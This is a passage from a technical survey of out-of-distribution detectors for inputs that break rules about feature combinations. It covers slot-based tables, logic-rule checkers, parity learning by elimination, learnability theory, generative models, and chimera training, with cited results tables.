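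A test image gets one of three scores, depending on its labels, and a low score marks it as OOD. Let $P$ be the confidence in the label of the whole image and $p_{\max}$ the highest confidence of any slot. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the highest confidences for the dominant label and for another label.

| Labels of the slots | Score |
|---|---|
| All the same | $P\cdot p_{\max}$ |
| Mixed, and the collection is in the table | $1-(1-p_a)(1-p_b)$, averaged over the other labels |
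| Mixed, and the collection is not in the table | $p_{\max}$ |

OCO does not reject an image just because its combination of labels is new. Suppose two labels have confidences of 0.8 and 0.5. The image scores 0.9 if their combination is in the table and 0.8 if it isn't. OCO is therefore weakest when recognition works best. With two labels at 0.99, a forbidden combination scores 0.99, while a normal picture with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 scores only 0.98. A detector that flagged every combination missing from the table would catch the forbidden one, but it would also flag every normal combination absent from training.

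In the shape-and-colour example, OCO would not be able to check the combination of shape and colour. A coloured circle is one object, and each slot produces one label, so if the classes are shapes, the table contains no colours. The method suits rules that relate separate objects, such as a connector and its cable, provided that the classifier has labels for both.

Dai and colleagues tested OCO on two ordinary near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, but not on forbidden combinations. Both sets contain objects from classes outside the thousand that the network learned. SSB-hard has 980 such classes, chosen for their similarity to the known ones. NINCO is the hand-cleaned set that Rozumnyi and colleagues also used.

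| Network | OOD set | OCO, AUROC | Best of the nine rivals, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet | SSB-hard | 73.2% | 72.1% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet | NINCO | 81.8% | 79.9% |
| DINOv2 | SSB-hard | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| DINOv2 | NINCO | 81.3% | 81.5% |

So the gains on near-OOD data are small with one network and absent with the other. OODD, which did best on SSB-hard, has an advantage because it collects suspicious embeddings from the test images as they arrive. NNGuide, which combines a nearest-neighbour score with the energy score, did much worse than OCO on all four rows, with AUROCs between 57.2% and 70.7%. The comparison did not include the plain Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score.

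An ablation on a 200-class version of ImageNet separates the effect of the slots from that of the combination scores. Adding the reconstruction task raised the average AUROC from 90.8% to 92.8%, and then adding the three scores raised it to 93.7%. Without the reconstruction task, the three scores made detection worse. Performance peaked at six slots and dropped sharply with more, because the extra slots split single objects into pieces.

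Entries in the table may also reflect regular mistakes by the network rather than real objects. In a picture of a kelpie, a breed of sheepdog, the slots that covered the background produced the labels "slug" and "stick insect". Such mistakes can still help detection, because unfamiliar pictures tend to produce different ones. With the same 200 classes, 54.9% of normal test images had a collection in the table, while 67.9% of images from iNaturalist, a far-OOD set of plants and animals, did not. Near-OOD images matched the table more often than far-OOD ones, so this signal is also weaker for images that are already hard to detect.

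### Checking written rules

When people already know the rule, a detector doesn't have to collect combinations from data. In 2024, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, proposed a detector called LogicOOD that checks an image against rules written in first-order logic. Their main example is German traffic signs. Three separate networks report the type of sign, its colour and its shape. One of the rules is

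$$\text{is\_a}(z,\text{stop sign})\;\rightarrow\;\text{has\_color}(z,\text{red})\wedge\text{has\_shape}(z,\text{octagon})$$

where $z$ stands for the three reports. If they are "stop sign, red, octagon", the rule holds. If they are "stop sign, blue, octagon", a program written in the logic language Prolog finds a contradiction, and LogicOOD gives the image the highest possible outlier score. When the reports satisfy every rule, the outlier score depends on how unsure the three networks are. The 43 types of sign, with all the possible colours and shapes, give 1,720 combinations, of which the rules allow 43.

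LogicOOD handles the shape-and-colour example directly. It needs the rules "circles are red" and "squares are blue", and a blue circle breaks the first rule. Like the table, it assumes that each network predicts its own property without inferring it from the other property.

In the published traffic-sign tests, the OOD images are textures, indoor and outdoor scenes and other unrelated pictures, with no blue stop signs. LogicOOD rejects many of them because its three networks' predictions contradict one another. For one such picture, the first network predicted a priority-road sign with 100% confidence. The other two predicted a red square, but a priority-road sign is a yellow square, so LogicOOD rejected the picture.

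Kirchheim and colleagues also wrote rules for 16 kinds of primate (a gibbon is a lesser ape, and an ape is not a monkey) and for the colours of 33 kinds of fruit. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Detector | Traffic signs | Primates | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 86.08 | 73.90 | 74.55 |
| Average uncertainty of the networks | 99.77 | 95.89 | 98.19 |
| LogicOOD (rules and uncertainty) | 99.85 | 92.19 | 98.51 |
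| Mahalanobis | 99.70 | 98.18 | 99.86 |

The rules helped slightly on signs and fruit but hurt on primates. The network for the 16 primate classes mislabelled 18.6% of normal images, and a wrong label often contradicts the other reports. Of the normal images that LogicOOD rejected, 46.8% had a wrong class label. Rejecting these mislabelled images counts as a false alarm in an OOD test, but it is useful for catching the classifier's mistakes. The Mahalanobis score beat LogicOOD on primates and fruit, which is unsurprising when the OOD images are unrelated pictures. The tests don't show which of the two would detect more wrongly coloured signs.

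The AUROC of 86.08% for rules alone on traffic signs also shows how often unrelated pictures pass the check. When a detector outputs only yes or no, its AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the share of OOD images it catches and the share of normal images it wrongly flags. Here that difference is 72 percentage points. If the networks seldom err on real signs, about a quarter of the unrelated pictures must have produced a permitted combination. Independent and uniform guesses would produce one only 1 time in 40, since each type of sign allows one of 40 pairs of colour and shape.

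### Weighted rules

Strict rules fail when normal data contain exceptions. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, therefore give each rule a weight. If $\varphi_i(x)$ is 1 when the image satisfies rule $i$ and 0 otherwise, the outlier score is

$$D(x)=-\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

The weights come from the normal data, so rules that nearly always hold get large weights. The rule that a stop sign is an octagon has a weight of 4.89. In the underlying probability model, a combination that satisfies this rule is $e^{4.89}$ (about 133) times as likely as an otherwise equivalent one that breaks it.

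Weights made no difference on traffic signs, where the rules have no exceptions. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labeled with attributes such as "young" and "wearing lipstick", weights raised the AUROC of the rules from 51.1% to 84.1%. The Mahalanobis score alone reached 95.1%, and combining it with the weighted rules raised this to 96.0%. Again, all the OOD images were unrelated to the normal ones.

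Nobody had written rules for CelebA, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier searched for them. They tried 702 candidates with at most two attributes each, and kept a rule if it improved the detection of texture images by at least one percentage point. The five rules they kept include the plausible "if someone wears lipstick, they have no beard", but also "if someone wears heavy makeup, they have grey hair". The second is usually false, but with a negative weight, breaking it can count as evidence that a face is normal. The search therefore found rules that help distinguish faces from textures, whether or not they are true of faces. It also required OOD examples and could not find rules that involve more than two attributes.

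Detection was much worse without separate networks. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier retrained the traffic-sign system to predict all three properties from a single shared embedding, with a small linear classifier for each, the AUROC of the strict rules fell from 86.2% to 47.7%, which is worse than guessing. Presumably, the shared embedding of an unrelated picture resembles that of some real sign, so all three classifiers predict that sign's properties and the combination passes the check.

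### Why pairs are not enough

The table of pairs fails on parity over three properties, for the same reason as the covariance matrix. Add size to the example, with small as 0 and large as 1, and let an object be normal when the sum of its three values is even. The normal objects are then small red circles, small blue squares, large red squares and large blue circles. A small blue circle is faulty, but each of its pairs also occurs in a normal object:

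| Pair in the small blue circle | Normal object with the same pair |
|---|---|
| Small and blue | Small blue square |
| Small and circle | Small red circle |
| Blue and circle | Large blue circle |

The same is true of the other three faulty objects, so a table that accepts all the normal objects also accepts all the faulty ones.

Software testing researchers measure this with *set difference combinatorial coverage*, the share of combinations of $t$ values in one dataset that never occur in another. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies it to machine learning. Between the faulty and the normal objects, it is 0% for pairs and 100% for triples. For parity over $n$ features, it stays at 0% until $t$ reaches $n$.

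A table of triples would solve the example with four entries. OCO's table, which holds whole collections, could do the same if the three properties were labels of separate objects. CoOD could detect violations of a parity rule about the positions of parts if it had stored every normal layout. A normal layout missing from the store could look stranger than a faulty one, just as the unseen legal string does in the four-bit example. LogicOOD can express the rule in one line, since first-order logic can express exclusive-or.

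### The growth in the number of combinations

Tables become impractical as the number of properties grows. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which studies how well training data cover the conditions a system will meet, counts the possible states by multiplying the number of values of each property. With ten values per property, the sizes are:

| Properties | Pairs | Triples | Complete combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
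| 3 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 120,000 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 19,000 | 1,140,000 | 100 billion billion |

False alarms on normal combinations missing from the training data usually limit a table before memory does, because the table needs to store only the combinations that occurred in training. If all normal combinations are equally common, keeping false alarms below 5% takes an average of about three training examples per combination, which leaves each combination with a probability of $e^{-3}$, or 5.0%, of being absent. Even parity over 20 bits would therefore require about 1.6 million examples. Real combinations are seldom equally common, and covering the rare ones takes far more examples.

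Training data usually cover real inputs better than this count suggests. Six slots and a thousand labels allow about 1.4 quadrillion collections, far more than ImageNet's 1.3 million training images could cover. Yet in the smaller test, where 200 labels still allow 96 billion collections, more than half of the normal test images matched a stored collection. *Blind-Spot Mass* makes the same point with an effective number of states, which is smaller than the full product because physical constraints rule out some states and others are equivalent. For wearable sensors, correcting for the device's orientation merges many states into one.

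Small tables may also be enough in practice. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes that most software failures are caused by interactions between a few parameters. Most rules in MVTec's dataset likewise concern counts or matches between two things. A table of pairs is therefore a sensible first check, and parity over many features is closer to a worst case than to a typical product rule.

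A written rule avoids the growth because checking an input against it doesn't require a list of the permitted combinations. For example, a program can test the parity of 20 bits by adding them up, without any example combinations. Kirchheim and colleagues prove that listing every combination a set of rules permits is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

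Recognition errors remain, and parity is especially sensitive to them because a single wrong bit reverses the result. If each network is right 99% of the time and errs independently, a three-bit parity check is wrong on 2.9% of inputs and a 20-bit check on 16.6%. At 95% accuracy, the 20-bit check is wrong on 43.9% of inputs, barely better than chance, even though the parity rule is correct.

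## Learning the rule from normal data or from manufactured violations

LogicOOD can check a parity rule in one line, but someone has to know the rule to write that line. Often nobody does, and the only evidence is a collection of inputs that obey the rule. Without noise, those inputs are more than enough to learn a parity rule.

### Recovering parity by elimination

Nearest-neighbour scoring on 1,000 legal 20-bit strings had an AUROC of about 0.37. Yet all legal strings satisfy a single linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and ordinary elimination can find it. Write the unknown rule as

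$$a_1x_1+a_2x_2+\dots+a_nx_n=0 \pmod 2$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if bit $i$ belongs to the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Each training string supplies values for the $x_i$ and so gives one equation for the unknown $a_i$. With four bits and even parity, three training strings might give:

| Training string | Equation |
|---|---|
| 1100 | $a_1+a_2=0$ |
| 1010 | $a_1+a_3=0$ |
| 0101 | $a_2+a_4=0$ |

Adding the first two equations eliminates $a_1$ and leaves $a_2+a_3=0$. Two bits that sum to 0 modulo 2 are equal, so all four unknowns are equal. If they are all 0, the equation places no constraint on the bits, so the only real rule that fits is that the four bits have an even sum. This rule accepts the unseen string 1111, which a nearest-neighbour detector with seven stored strings ranked as more anomalous than every violation.

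For 20 bits, elimination needs at least 19 strings. Some random strings are sums of earlier ones and add nothing, so it usually takes a few more. The probability that $m$ random legal strings determine the rule is

$$\prod_{j=m-18}^{m}\big(1-2^{-j}\big)$$

which is 29% for 19 strings, 97% for 24 and 99.9% for 29. If the rule might require an odd sum instead, one more string is enough: adding the first string to all the others cancels the unknown constant.

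Irrelevant bits have little effect on elimination. With 100 random bits added to each string, it still finds the rule from 124 strings 97% of the time, and the solution has $a_i=0$ for every irrelevant bit. Elimination is also unlikely to produce a false rule. If the 20-bit strings obey no parity rule, the chance that some rule fits a sample of 40 is less than one in a million.

### What the detector must assume in advance

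Elimination works because it searches only for parity rules. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study how strong the assumptions must be to learn a detector without OOD data. In their framework, the learner receives a list of possible worlds, each with one ID and one OOD distribution. It also receives samples from one world's ID distribution, without a label identifying that world.

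Their cautious procedure accepts an input only if no world that fits the samples could produce it as an OOD input. For parity, this means eliminating the rules that the samples contradict. After 1100 and 1010, three rules still fit: the first three bits have an even sum, all four do, or the last bit is 0. The procedure accepts only the four strings that satisfy all three rules: 0000, 1100, 1010 and 0110. After 0101 arrives, one rule remains and the procedure accepts all eight legal strings. It never accepts a violation, and more data can only reduce its false alarms.

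Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two senses of "learnable". In the stronger sense, one fixed number of examples is enough for every world on the list. In the weaker sense, the detector eventually has enough examples, but the number it needs can depend on the world.

| What the detector knows in advance | Learnable in the weaker sense | Learnable in the stronger sense |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions do not overlap | No | No |
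| The regions are more than a known distance apart | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and either density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

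The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and others that a condition similar to finite VC dimension is enough to make OOD detection learnable. VC dimension is a standard measure of a rule family's complexity, and in ordinary classification a family is learnable if it is finite. The counterexample uses acceptance rules that each exclude a single point between 0 and 1. This family has a VC dimension of only 1, but a learner can't tell from ID samples which point to exclude.

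The second row shows that a rule can be learnable but require too many examples to be practical. The detector in its proof accepts any input that falls within a ball around a training example, with a radius no larger than the known gap. For parity on bits, a violation can be at distance 1 from a legal string, so the radius must be smaller than 1 and the detector accepts only the strings it was trained on. It needs about 1.6 million examples for 20 bits. Elimination also comes with a guarantee, but it needs only about 24 examples because it assumes the rule is a parity.

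### Noise, and methods that only use averages

A single bad training string can make elimination fail to find the rule. If recording errors make 5% of 1,000 training strings break the 20-bit rule, the only solution to all 1,000 equations is almost certainly $a_i=0$ for every bit.

With 20 bits, this is easy to fix by trying several random batches of strings. A batch of 24 has a 29% chance of containing no errors, so a few attempts will usually produce the right rule. It is easy to recognise because it holds for about 95% of all the strings, while a wrong rule holds for about half. With 100 bits and 20% errors, however, a batch needs at least 99 strings, and all of them are clean only about once in 4 billion attempts. A computer that could test every possible parity would still find the rule from a modest sample, but 100 bits allow about $10^{30}$ parities. Cryptographers call this problem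 learning parity with noise and have long treated it as intractable for long strings.

A second obstacle affects methods that learn only from averages over the data, such as means and covariances. Michael Kearns's statistical-query model describes such methods. A learner may ask for the average of any function $q$ with values between −1 and 1, and receives an answer that is accurate to within some tolerance $\tau$. Let $\chi_S(x)$ be +1 if the bits in a set $S$ have an even sum and −1 otherwise. If the data are uniform over the strings that obey the rule on $S$, then

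$$\mathbb E_{\text{legal}}[q]-\mathbb E_{\text{all}}[q]=\mathbb E_{\text{all}}[q\,\chi_S]$$

The right-hand side is the correlation between the query and the hidden parity. For any one query, the squares of these correlations over all possible sets $S$ sum to at most 1. Fewer than $1/\tau^2$ parities can therefore have a correlation larger than $\tau$ with the query, and for all the others, the answer may be the same as for strings with no rule.

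With a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out fewer than 10,000 candidates. Learning a rule over 20 bits is therefore feasible, taking a little over 100 queries in the worst case, but 100 bits would take about $10^{26}$. Elimination is not subject to this limit because it uses the exact bits of individual strings. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is closer to the average-based methods because each step typically averages over a batch of examples.

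Short parity rules are much easier to learn. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100, so a program can test every three-bit parity directly, even with noise. Parity is hard when many bits are relevant and either the data are noisy or the method relies on averages.

### What standard statistical models leave out

Perhaps dependencies like parity are too rare to matter. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, argue the opposite. They study synergy, meaning structure that is present in three or more variables together but in no smaller group of them. Their main measure, O-information, compares synergy with redundancy, which is information that several variables share:

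$$\Omega=(n-2)\,H(X)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(X_j)-H(X_{-j})\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $X$ is all $n$ variables together, and $X_{-j}$ is all of them except the $j$-th. A negative $\Omega$ means synergy dominates. For two coins and their XOR, $\Omega=2+3(1-2)=-1$. The same calculation gives $2-n$ for parity over $n$ bits, or −18 for 20 bits.

Liardi and colleagues drew probability distributions at random and found that synergy became more dominant as the number of variables grew. For binary variables under a uniform prior, their formula implies that the average O-information falls by about 0.28 bits with each added variable, compared with 1 bit for parity. Among random Gaussian distributions over eight variables, fewer than one in a thousand had positive O-information.

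They then fitted models with only pairwise interactions. These reproduced each mean and covariance to within 1% on average but lost much of the synergy, and the loss grew with the number of variables. Parity is the extreme case, since the pairwise model that fits three-bit even parity is three independent coin flips. Liardi and colleagues also prove that synergy can never dominate in a tree-structured model, where each variable depends directly on at most one other. Such models are popular partly because an efficient algorithm can find the best tree, whereas finding the best general structure is NP-hard.

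This supports the earlier results on covariance matrices, but it doesn't show that distance-based detectors usually fail. A covariance matrix can capture synergy in this sense. The Gaussian examples are mostly synergistic, yet means and covariances fully describe a Gaussian distribution, so a Mahalanobis detector uses all the information about it. The random distributions are also a poor guide to real data, where physical causes may create much redundancy. Liardi and colleagues leave open how common synergy is in real systems and did not test any detectors.

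### When generative models learn a rule

A generative model learns to produce new examples like its training data, so it might pick up an unstated rule. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) tested this in *The two clocks and the innovation window* with black-and-white 6 × 6-pixel images. They divided the pixels into groups of equal size, each with even parity in every training image. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and GPT-style models, which predict one pixel at a time.

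They recorded the point in training when more than 90% of generated images obey the rule in every group, and the point when more than 10% are exact copies of training images. Between the two, most generated images obey the rule and are new. The table shows the first point for diffusion models trained on 4,096 images.

| Pixels per group | Legal patterns per group | Training steps until the rule holds |
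|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 4 | about 10,000 |
| 4 | 8 | about 100,000 |
| 6 | 32 | unreliable |
| 9 or more | 256 or more | not within a million |

Models began memorising their training images after about the same number of steps whatever the rule. The fitted formula for $N$ images is $35\,N^{1.14}$ steps, or roughly 460,000 for 4,096 images. More data therefore gives a model more time to learn a hard rule before it memorises. With six pixels per group, a model trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images memorised them before it learned the rule, but with 4,096 or more it learned the rule first. Larger models learned faster and memorised sooner, and even the largest failed to learn the rule with groups of nine.

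The diffusion model failed with nine-pixel groups even though no legal pattern was missing. Each of the 256 patterns occurred about 16 times in each of the four groups. A table of legal patterns for each group would have caught every violation, and elimination would usually find the rules from about 40 of the 4,096 images. Both methods have an advantage over the diffusion model, because the table requires knowing the groups and elimination assumes parity. The models' successes with small groups are also weaker evidence of learning parity than they seem, because a model could succeed by learning a list of legal patterns and recombining them. Wang and colleagues found little sign that the model produced legal groups it had not seen.

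Some rules that involve many pixels are easy to learn. When every image had the same total number of white pixels, a diffusion model learned the rule about as quickly as parity over two pixels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the correction each rule requires. Correcting a wrong total requires only the sum of the pixels, while correcting parity over a group requires the product of all its members. A covariance matrix can detect both the fixed total and two-pixel parity, since each leaves a direction without variance. A generative model would add most for parity over three to six pixels, which a covariance matrix misses.

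### Could likelihood serve as the detector?

A model that has learned the rule should assign violations low probability. Suppose a model for groups of three generates legal images 90% of the time. There are $4^{12}$ legal images, and 12 times as many with exactly one broken group. Even if the model put the remaining 10% of its probability entirely on images with one broken group, the average legal image would be 0.9 / (0.1/12) = 108 times as probable as the average image with one broken group.

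Wang and colleagues measured the losses that such a detector would use on training images, unseen legal images and random images, but they did not compute an AUROC. Early in training, the losses were the same for all three. Once the model had learned the rule, random images had a higher loss than the other two kinds. In the GPT-style model, this difference came from the last pixel in each group, which the rule determines from the earlier ones. Random images are an easy test, though, because they break the rule in about half of their groups, whereas a realistic violation might break it in only one.

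Memorisation would then damage the detector. As the model began to memorise its training data, the loss on unseen legal images rose above the loss on training images. In the GPT-style model, the increase affected every pixel after about the eleventh, presumably because a dozen free bits are enough to single out one of 4,096 images. The detector would give unseen legal images high anomaly scores even though they obey the rule, much as a nearest-neighbour detector does. The best time to stop training is before this gap opens, and finding that point requires some held-out legal images but no violations.

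How the detector uses the losses also matters. In the language-model monitors that Feng and colleagues tested, averaging over a whole conversation hid the few surprising words. Similarly, the largest loss at any single pixel would be a better signal of one broken group than the average over 36 pixels. A diffusion model's loss separated legal from random images mainly when the added noise had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 2, on a scale where neighbouring images are 2 apart. With less noise, the model restores the nearest black-and-white image, whether or not it is legal.

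Likelihood is therefore a plausible way to detect violations of rules that the model learns before it memorises its training data. It would not help with parity over nine or more pixels, at least with the models and training times in this study. Wang and colleagues connect that failure to the known difficulty of learning parities over many bits.

### Building violations from normal examples

When the rule is known but the data contain no violations, a detector can train on artificial ones. Chimera training, a version by Ascárate and colleagues, combines features from different examples and uses the rule to calculate the correct label for each combination.

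Chimera training can make a violation of the rule "if the connectors have two ports, the cable is yellow" from two normal pictures. One shows 2-port connectors with a yellow cable, and the other shows 3-port connectors with a blue cable. The method uses the first picture's features as evidence about the connectors and the second picture's as evidence about the cable. Together, these features indicate 2-port connectors and a cable that isn't yellow. No one has to draw a blue cable between 2-port connectors, because the method joins lists of numbers rather than images.

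The full procedure has two stages. First, a network learns to recognise the individual concepts, such as connector types and cable colours, from labelled examples. Then the method turns the rule into a graph with concepts at the bottom and logical operators above them. Each operator gets its own small network, or gate, which receives the features of its two inputs and estimates whether that part of the rule is true. Training starts with the lowest gates and works upwards. For a gate with operator $\circ$, a chimera from examples $i$ and $j$ has the input and target

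$$\big[\,h_{\text{left}}(x_i),\;h_{\text{right}}(x_j)\,\big],\qquad t_{\text{left}}(y_i)\circ t_{\text{right}}(y_j)$$

where $h$ stands for features and $t$ for the true value of each part, calculated from the concept labels $y$. At the lowest level, both inputs are features of a whole image, so the gate must learn which information to take from each copy. At test time, both copies come from the same image, and the method needs no concept labels.

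Ascárate and colleagues tested the method on CLEVRER (computer-generated videos of colliding objects), Open Images (photographs) and VidOR (home videos). The baseline multiplies the predicted probabilities of the concepts as if the concepts were independent. The table gives average AUROCs for detecting violations of individual rules.

| Method | CLEVRER | Open Images | VidOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent probabilities | 0.750 | 0.821 | 0.490 |
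| Gates without chimeras | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One network for the whole rule, with chimeras | 0.829 | 0.893 | 0.708 |
| Gates with chimeras | 0.833 | 0.899 | 0.724 |

Without chimeras, every training example obeys the rule, so a gate can reach zero loss by always outputting "true", which explains the 0.500. The small difference between the last two rows shows that nearly all the improvement comes from the artificial violations. The graph of gates mainly helps identify which part of a rule an input has broken.

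On CLEVR, a set of still images with simpler rules, the independent baseline already scored 0.9995. Ascárate and colleagues attribute the baseline's weaker results on CLEVRER to events that depend on one another, such as a collision and its timing. Uncertain recognition must also play a part, because if the concept network were always right and fully confident, its probabilities would all be 0 or 1, and multiplying them would give the correct answer even when the events depended on one another.

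### How hard were the rules?

All the rules in these scores are implications, and some of them hardly test combinations. One Open Images rule is "if there is a tree, there is a palm tree". It looks odd because the natural rule, that every palm tree is a tree, can't be broken when the labels mark every palm as a tree. Of the 3,611 validation images with trees, 122 have palms, so about 97% of the tree images count as violations. A detector could do well on this rule by recognising trees and ignoring palms. The method can also handle "if and only if", the negation of XOR, but the only published example demonstrates it with a self-contradictory rule.

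The training data also contained real violations, since the 25 simple VidOR rules held in only 75% to 92% of the training videos where their condition applied. Ascárate and colleagues removed violations when training the gates without chimeras, but their published algorithm trains the concept network on the whole training set, so the network could see each concept without its usual partner. Without such examples, it might infer one concept from the other, as with the red circles and blue squares. In that case, a chimera would still have the correct label, but the features of a real violation might not show the mismatch. An experiment with no violations at either stage would show how serious this problem is.

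Unlike elimination, chimera training thus needs labels for every concept and a complete rule. But it can work with photographs and uncertain recognition, where there are no exact bits to put into equations.

### Why generic outliers may not teach the rule

Outlier exposure, a common alternative, trains a detector on some OOD examples without reference to any rule. Garov and Chaudhuri note that it often improves detection, though their theory does not cover it. Ascárate and colleagues compared chimeras only with methods that use the rule, so there is no direct measurement of how well generic outliers would work on the same task.

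The value of outliers used in training depends on which features separate them from the normal data. For example, a detector trained to tell correct pictures of connectors from photographs of animals can do so perfectly by recognising connectors, so the training loss doesn't require it to compare connector type with cable colour. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained with cups and skyscrapers as outliers had a similar problem with hamsters and mice.

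Outliers made from the normal features are more useful. For the 20-bit rule, these could be random strings. Half of them are legal by chance, so with equal numbers of normal strings and outliers, a legal string is normal with probability 2/3 and a violation is normal with probability 0. An ideal classifier would therefore rank every legal string above every violation. However, the legal outliers act as label noise, so a neural network would have to solve a problem close to learning parity with noise.

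Changing one feature of a normal example is a better choice if most changes break the rule. Flipping any of the 20 bits produces a violation. But if the strings also have 100 irrelevant bits, a random flip breaks the rule only one time in six, and the other five times it produces a legal string mislabeled as a violation. SALAD and *LogiCo*, which train on corrupted layouts, probably benefit from the strict rules governing MVTec's products, where adding, removing or moving a part usually creates a fault. With looser rules, someone would have to know which changes matter, and chimera training gets that information from the rule.
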